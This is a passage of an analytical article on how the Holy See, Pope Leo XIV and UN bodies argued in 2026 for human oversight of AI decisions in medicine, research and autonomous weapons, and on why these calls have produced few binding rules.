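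The session's background report also dealt with access. In *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2026), the Secretary-General considered how policymakers in developing countries could design innovation policies that capture AI's benefits and limit its risks.

Zhang Xian of China, who chaired the session, summarised it at a science forum in New York on 6 May. In the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Statement by the Chair of the 29th session of the CSTD* (2026), he said participants had discussed ethical standards and the concentration of technological power, and had called for AI to be "human-centered". He added that speakers had stressed that AI is not a neutral technology. The Holy See made the same point in June, but the view is common and Zhang named no speakers, so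 his statement doesn't establish that Balestrero was among them. No available source credits Balestrero with any wording in either resolution.

Zhang gave a second summary to the Economic and Social Council on 21 July. In *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, Zhang (2026) said that participants feared AI could deepen existing divides in science and technology, and that governing AI must therefore go together with training and fair access to digital infrastructure. According to an automatic UN transcript, the presiding officer then asked whether any delegation wished to speak. None did, and the Council adopted both texts without objection.

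Earlier in the same meeting, Rolf Alter, who chairs a UN committee of experts on public administration, told the Council in a recorded message that governments using AI need clear arrangements for human oversight, auditing the systems and protection against bias. He was discussing government offices rather than laboratories or hospitals, but the idea of human oversight was evidently familiar enough for a UN committee to recommend it without controversy.

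The second text became the UN Economic and Social Council's *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026), which keeps the phrase about ethical, safe and inclusive AI in its preamble. Neither resolution binds a government. The commission's priority theme will change from AI to data governance at its next session, in April 2027.

### What UN agencies had already asked for

UN agencies had been making Balestrero's point for years, in more detail than the paraphrase of his speech. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. They agreed that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision when it may be a matter of life and death or would be hard to reverse.

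UNESCO's members also asked governments to ensure that people always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, while accepting that AI can assist. This is broader than the Vatican's rule in paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et nova*, which covers treatment but may not cover diagnosis. A clinic that let software clear mammograms without a radiologist would go against UNESCO's recommendation but might not violate the Vatican's doctrinal note.

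The recommendation is also more flexible in one respect. UNESCO's members accepted that people may choose to hand control to AI in limited contexts because it works well, as long as humans remain responsible. That could allow the self-adjusting insulin pump.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, published its first full guidance on the ethics of AI in health in 2021. The first of its six principles is to protect human autonomy, which the WHO takes to mean that people should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. In 2024 it added guidance on large generative models, the kind behind chatbots. It warned, much as Balestrero did two years later, that health workers and patients might overlook a model's errors or improperly delegate difficult choices to it.

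UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point two months before the April session. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) quotes him calling for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", with healthcare among his examples. He also called for clear accountability, "so responsibility is never outsourced to an algorithm".

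| Source | Position on who decides | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | People take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment | Not binding, but governments must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done |
| WHO guidance, 2021 and 2024 | People stay in control of medical decisions | Advice to governments, developers and health services |
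| Guterres, February 2026 | People oversee every high-stakes decision | A speech |
| Economic and Social Council resolutions, July 2026 | None | Recommendations to governments and UN bodies |

A government that agreed with Balestrero in April could therefore cite a text it had probably already endorsed. In its information society resolution, *Assessment of the progress made* (2026), the UN Economic and Social Council acknowledged UNESCO's policy work on AI in a single paragraph but did not repeat what UNESCO recommends about decisions.

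The agencies' texts show that agreeing on wording was never the main obstacle. UNESCO's members agreed in a 2021 recommendation that people should always make the final diagnosis, but the next year researchers in Spain were testing a screening method in which no radiologist would read the low-risk scans. No international rule prohibited the test, and if the method proves safe, a health service might have good reason to adopt it despite the recommendation.

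### From "overly dependent" to "never be delegated"

The April warning is easy to confuse with another Vatican statement from the same month because the two use similar verbs. On 14 April, the Holy See (2026) told the UN's population commission in New York that care, education and the passing on of values "cannot be fully delegated to digital technology". That statement is about families and human relationships. Its reasoning, that care depends on presence, responsibility and love, has little bearing on whether software should choose a drug target.

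The Holy See's first statement after the Geneva session was mild. On 7 May, a day after Zhang addressed the same science forum in New York, a Vatican delegate read out *Shaping the future of science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2026). The delegate called progress in medicine and other fields extraordinary, and advised people who use AI not to become "overly dependent" on it for decisions. The advice comes from paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et nova*, which allows delegation under conditions. The delegate did not mention the ban in paragraph 74, although it was relevant to a forum on science policy.

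The Holy See made its next statement on 19 June, at a dialogue in New York with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist, who co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI. By then, Leo XIV had released *Magnifica humanitas*, and the Vatican's diplomats had begun to quote it. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's task of assessing the evidence, and argued that every AI system embodies choices "through what it measures, ignores, and optimises".

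This adds to the April warning, which concerned the moment when somebody hands over a decision. Designers make important decisions long before then, as when the designers of the American software chose past spending as a measure of illness. If the Holy See is right that ethics belongs in the design from the start, keeping a doctor in charge of each case is only part of the remedy.

The panel has 40 members and published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. IPS News reported that one of its main findings was that AI is advancing far faster than governments can understand it, let alone regulate it. Newswav's *UN clearing a path for AI governance* quotes the UN as saying that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards, or prescribe policy".

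Its value therefore depends on whether governments trust its account of the evidence. A critic in Tech Policy Press complained that the panel had smoothed over its members' disagreements by noting only that no member endorsed every point. The critic called for fuller, itemised disclosure from each member. This matters in medicine, where researchers disagree about how much a doctor's check improves on the software's answer. A minister deciding whether to require that check would learn more from a clear account of the dispute than from a statement all 40 experts could accept.

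Balestrero spoke next, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. As de Carvalho (2026) reported in *Holy See*, he said that good governance means using AI without "outsourcing or surrendering responsibility to an algorithm". Guterres had used a similar phrase in February, so if one man borrowed from the other, Balestrero borrowed from Guterres, though both may have picked up a common expression.

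He then went further than the paraphrase of his April remarks, saying that every critical choice made by an automated system must have human oversight and that speed and efficiency should not come before the effect on human lives. His reason was that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents". He wanted automated decisions by AI to be transparent, so that people could trace responsibility from a system's developers to the organisations that use it. He also repeated his 2025 complaint about the power of a few large companies.

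The July wording is more definite than the April wording, but it may also be more permissive. Anyone who asks for oversight of the critical choices that automated systems make accepts that such systems will make some. A clinic whose software sends out cancer results unless a radiologist objects by the end of the day could say that it has human oversight, but it would have a harder time saying that it has not delegated the decision. Balestrero may not have intended a concession, and de Carvalho's report gives only part of what he said. Still, a government turning his statements into law would have to choose between the two wordings, because the July wording would regulate this clinic and the April wording might ban its method.

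The Holy See also made its case to people in the technology business at the AI for Good summit, where it held an event on the encyclical. Balestrero appeared at the event. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation reports that the speakers included Paolo Carozza, who co-chairs the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Artur Kluz, who runs an investment firm.

In September, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and most senior diplomat, took up the argument at a high-level UN meeting on AI and human development. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development* quotes him as saying that it is necessary "to embrace the concept of limits", even though limits may seem contrary to progress. He feared that people with more money and technical resources might impose their own view of reality on everyone else. In the passages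 quoted, he did not specify any limits. Balestrero was equally general on 2 October, when he said technology will shape the future but "should not decide what kind of future it is", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat*.

Leo XIV was more specific on 30 October, when he received a group of AI researchers and Vatican officials. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised their meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The participants included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists what Leo told them:

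1. The future of AI is not fixed in advance.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
3. Certain decisions must never be delegated.
4. People must direct AI towards the common good.
5. Many of the ethical principles are already known, and the world now needs institutions that can put them into practice.

The third consideration is the closest the Church has come since April to repeating Balestrero's warning. Leo applied it to decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force. His examples were a person on a military target list and a person in a border control database, but many medical decisions also affect human life. His wording is ambiguous in the same way, though, because he said that people must never delegate such decisions and then asked for them to "remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which is a weaker requirement.

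The three adjectives do help. An overseer with twelve seconds for each scan is hardly effective, and one who doesn't know what the software was designed to predict is not informed. If Leo meant them strictly, requiring this kind of oversight would be nearly the same as requiring a person to make the decision.

Leo's second consideration is who is responsible for a mistake. He criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because people who are harmed could then find themselves confronting "a faceless entity". A patient injured by an automatic prescription would gain little from the right to sue a program that has no assets to pay damages.

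### Weapons as a test

The Holy See has campaigned for more than a decade against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The campaign shows how hard it is to turn a warning of this kind into a rule. The moral argument is the same as in medicine. At an earlier session of government experts, Fox News reported, Balestrero said that such weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities", because no set of algorithms can replicate a person's capacity for moral judgement.

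On autonomous weapons, by contrast, the Holy See has told governments what to do. In November 2026 it submitted a paper to a review conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See called for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons, and a ban on those that target people or are likely to kill or injure them by accident. It also warned that opposing sides' algorithms might react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict faster than anyone could control.

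InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the moratorium would apply while governments negotiated a binding treaty to ban the weapons described above and regulate the rest. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for AI that would supervise the development of these systems.

In August, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had also made a joint appeal for governments to start negotiating a binding instrument, saying the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". Leo XIV followed with his own appeal on 30 October. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as saying that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. In *Machines must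 never decide over life and death* (Nass, 2026), a Catholic commentator backed the call for a ban, arguing that a machine has no conscience and no understanding of human dignity.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold more talks, aimed at developing new rules within two years. Governments had already been discussing the subject for 13 years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported. The Holy See did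 not get the moratorium or the ban it wanted.

On this evidence, a UN rule about medical or scientific decisions is a long way off. The weapons campaign has so far produced only a promise of more talks, even with a treaty to build on, a group of experts, a specific proposal and the support of about half the world's governments, none of which the April warning had.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is too gloomy in one respect, because national law is a much more promising route for medicine than the UN. Governments have a strong reason to wait for one another before giving up autonomous weapons, since a country that gives them up while its enemy keeps them may lose a war. Requiring a doctor to approve every prescription would at most put a country's own health service at a disadvantage. California and the European Union have legislated on AI without waiting for a treaty, and Utah can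 end its prescription pilot at any time.

Weapons are also the easier moral case. A patient may well benefit from a machine choosing his treatment, if it chooses better than his doctor would, but hardly anybody argues that a person benefits from a machine deciding to kill him. Governments that could not agree to ban autonomous weapons are unlikely to want a ban on machines choosing treatments, and some would have good reasons not to want one.

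Even a binding treaty would have to define human control. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that real oversight of a weapon must cover its whole life cycle, not just the moment of attack. Hospital software needs the same oversight, since a doctor's approval comes only at the end.

### Moral guidance and policy

Critics can fairly object that the Vatican's statements since April on AI in medicine and research offer moral principles but few policy steps. A health minister could learn from them that oversight must be effective, but not how many scans a radiologist may review in an hour, which decisions count as critical, or what should happen to a clinic that ignores the rule. Leo came close to conceding this in his fifth consideration, when he told the scientists that the principles are largely known and the institutions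 are missing.

A defender can reply that, on weapons at least, the Holy See is only restating international law. Under the laws of war, a commander must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See argued in its November paper that applying these rules requires human virtues that no machine can exercise. If so, governments already have a duty to keep people in charge, and a treaty would only spell it out.

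Governments that oppose a treaty can use the same reply against the Holy See, saying that if existing law already covers autonomous weapons, no new law is needed. Whether existing law requires a human being to make every choice is also open to dispute. The law sets standards for an attack, and someone could argue that software might one day meet them better than a frightened soldier.

The reply has much less legal support in medicine. International human rights law protects the right to health and forbids medical experiments on people without their free consent. A patient could use the first protection to demand decent care and the second to refuse to be a test subject for untried software, but neither requires a doctor to choose the treatment. The closest thing to such a rule is UNESCO's recommendation, which is not binding, so a government that accepted Balestrero's argument would have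 to write the law itself.

The Holy See could have helped with that without drafting a statute. At the Global Dialogue, for example, it could have asked governments to publish a list of the health decisions that hospital software makes on its own, and to measure how often the people overseeing its other decisions catch an error. Either request would have fitted into a three-minute speech without requiring delegates to agree about conscience or the soul.
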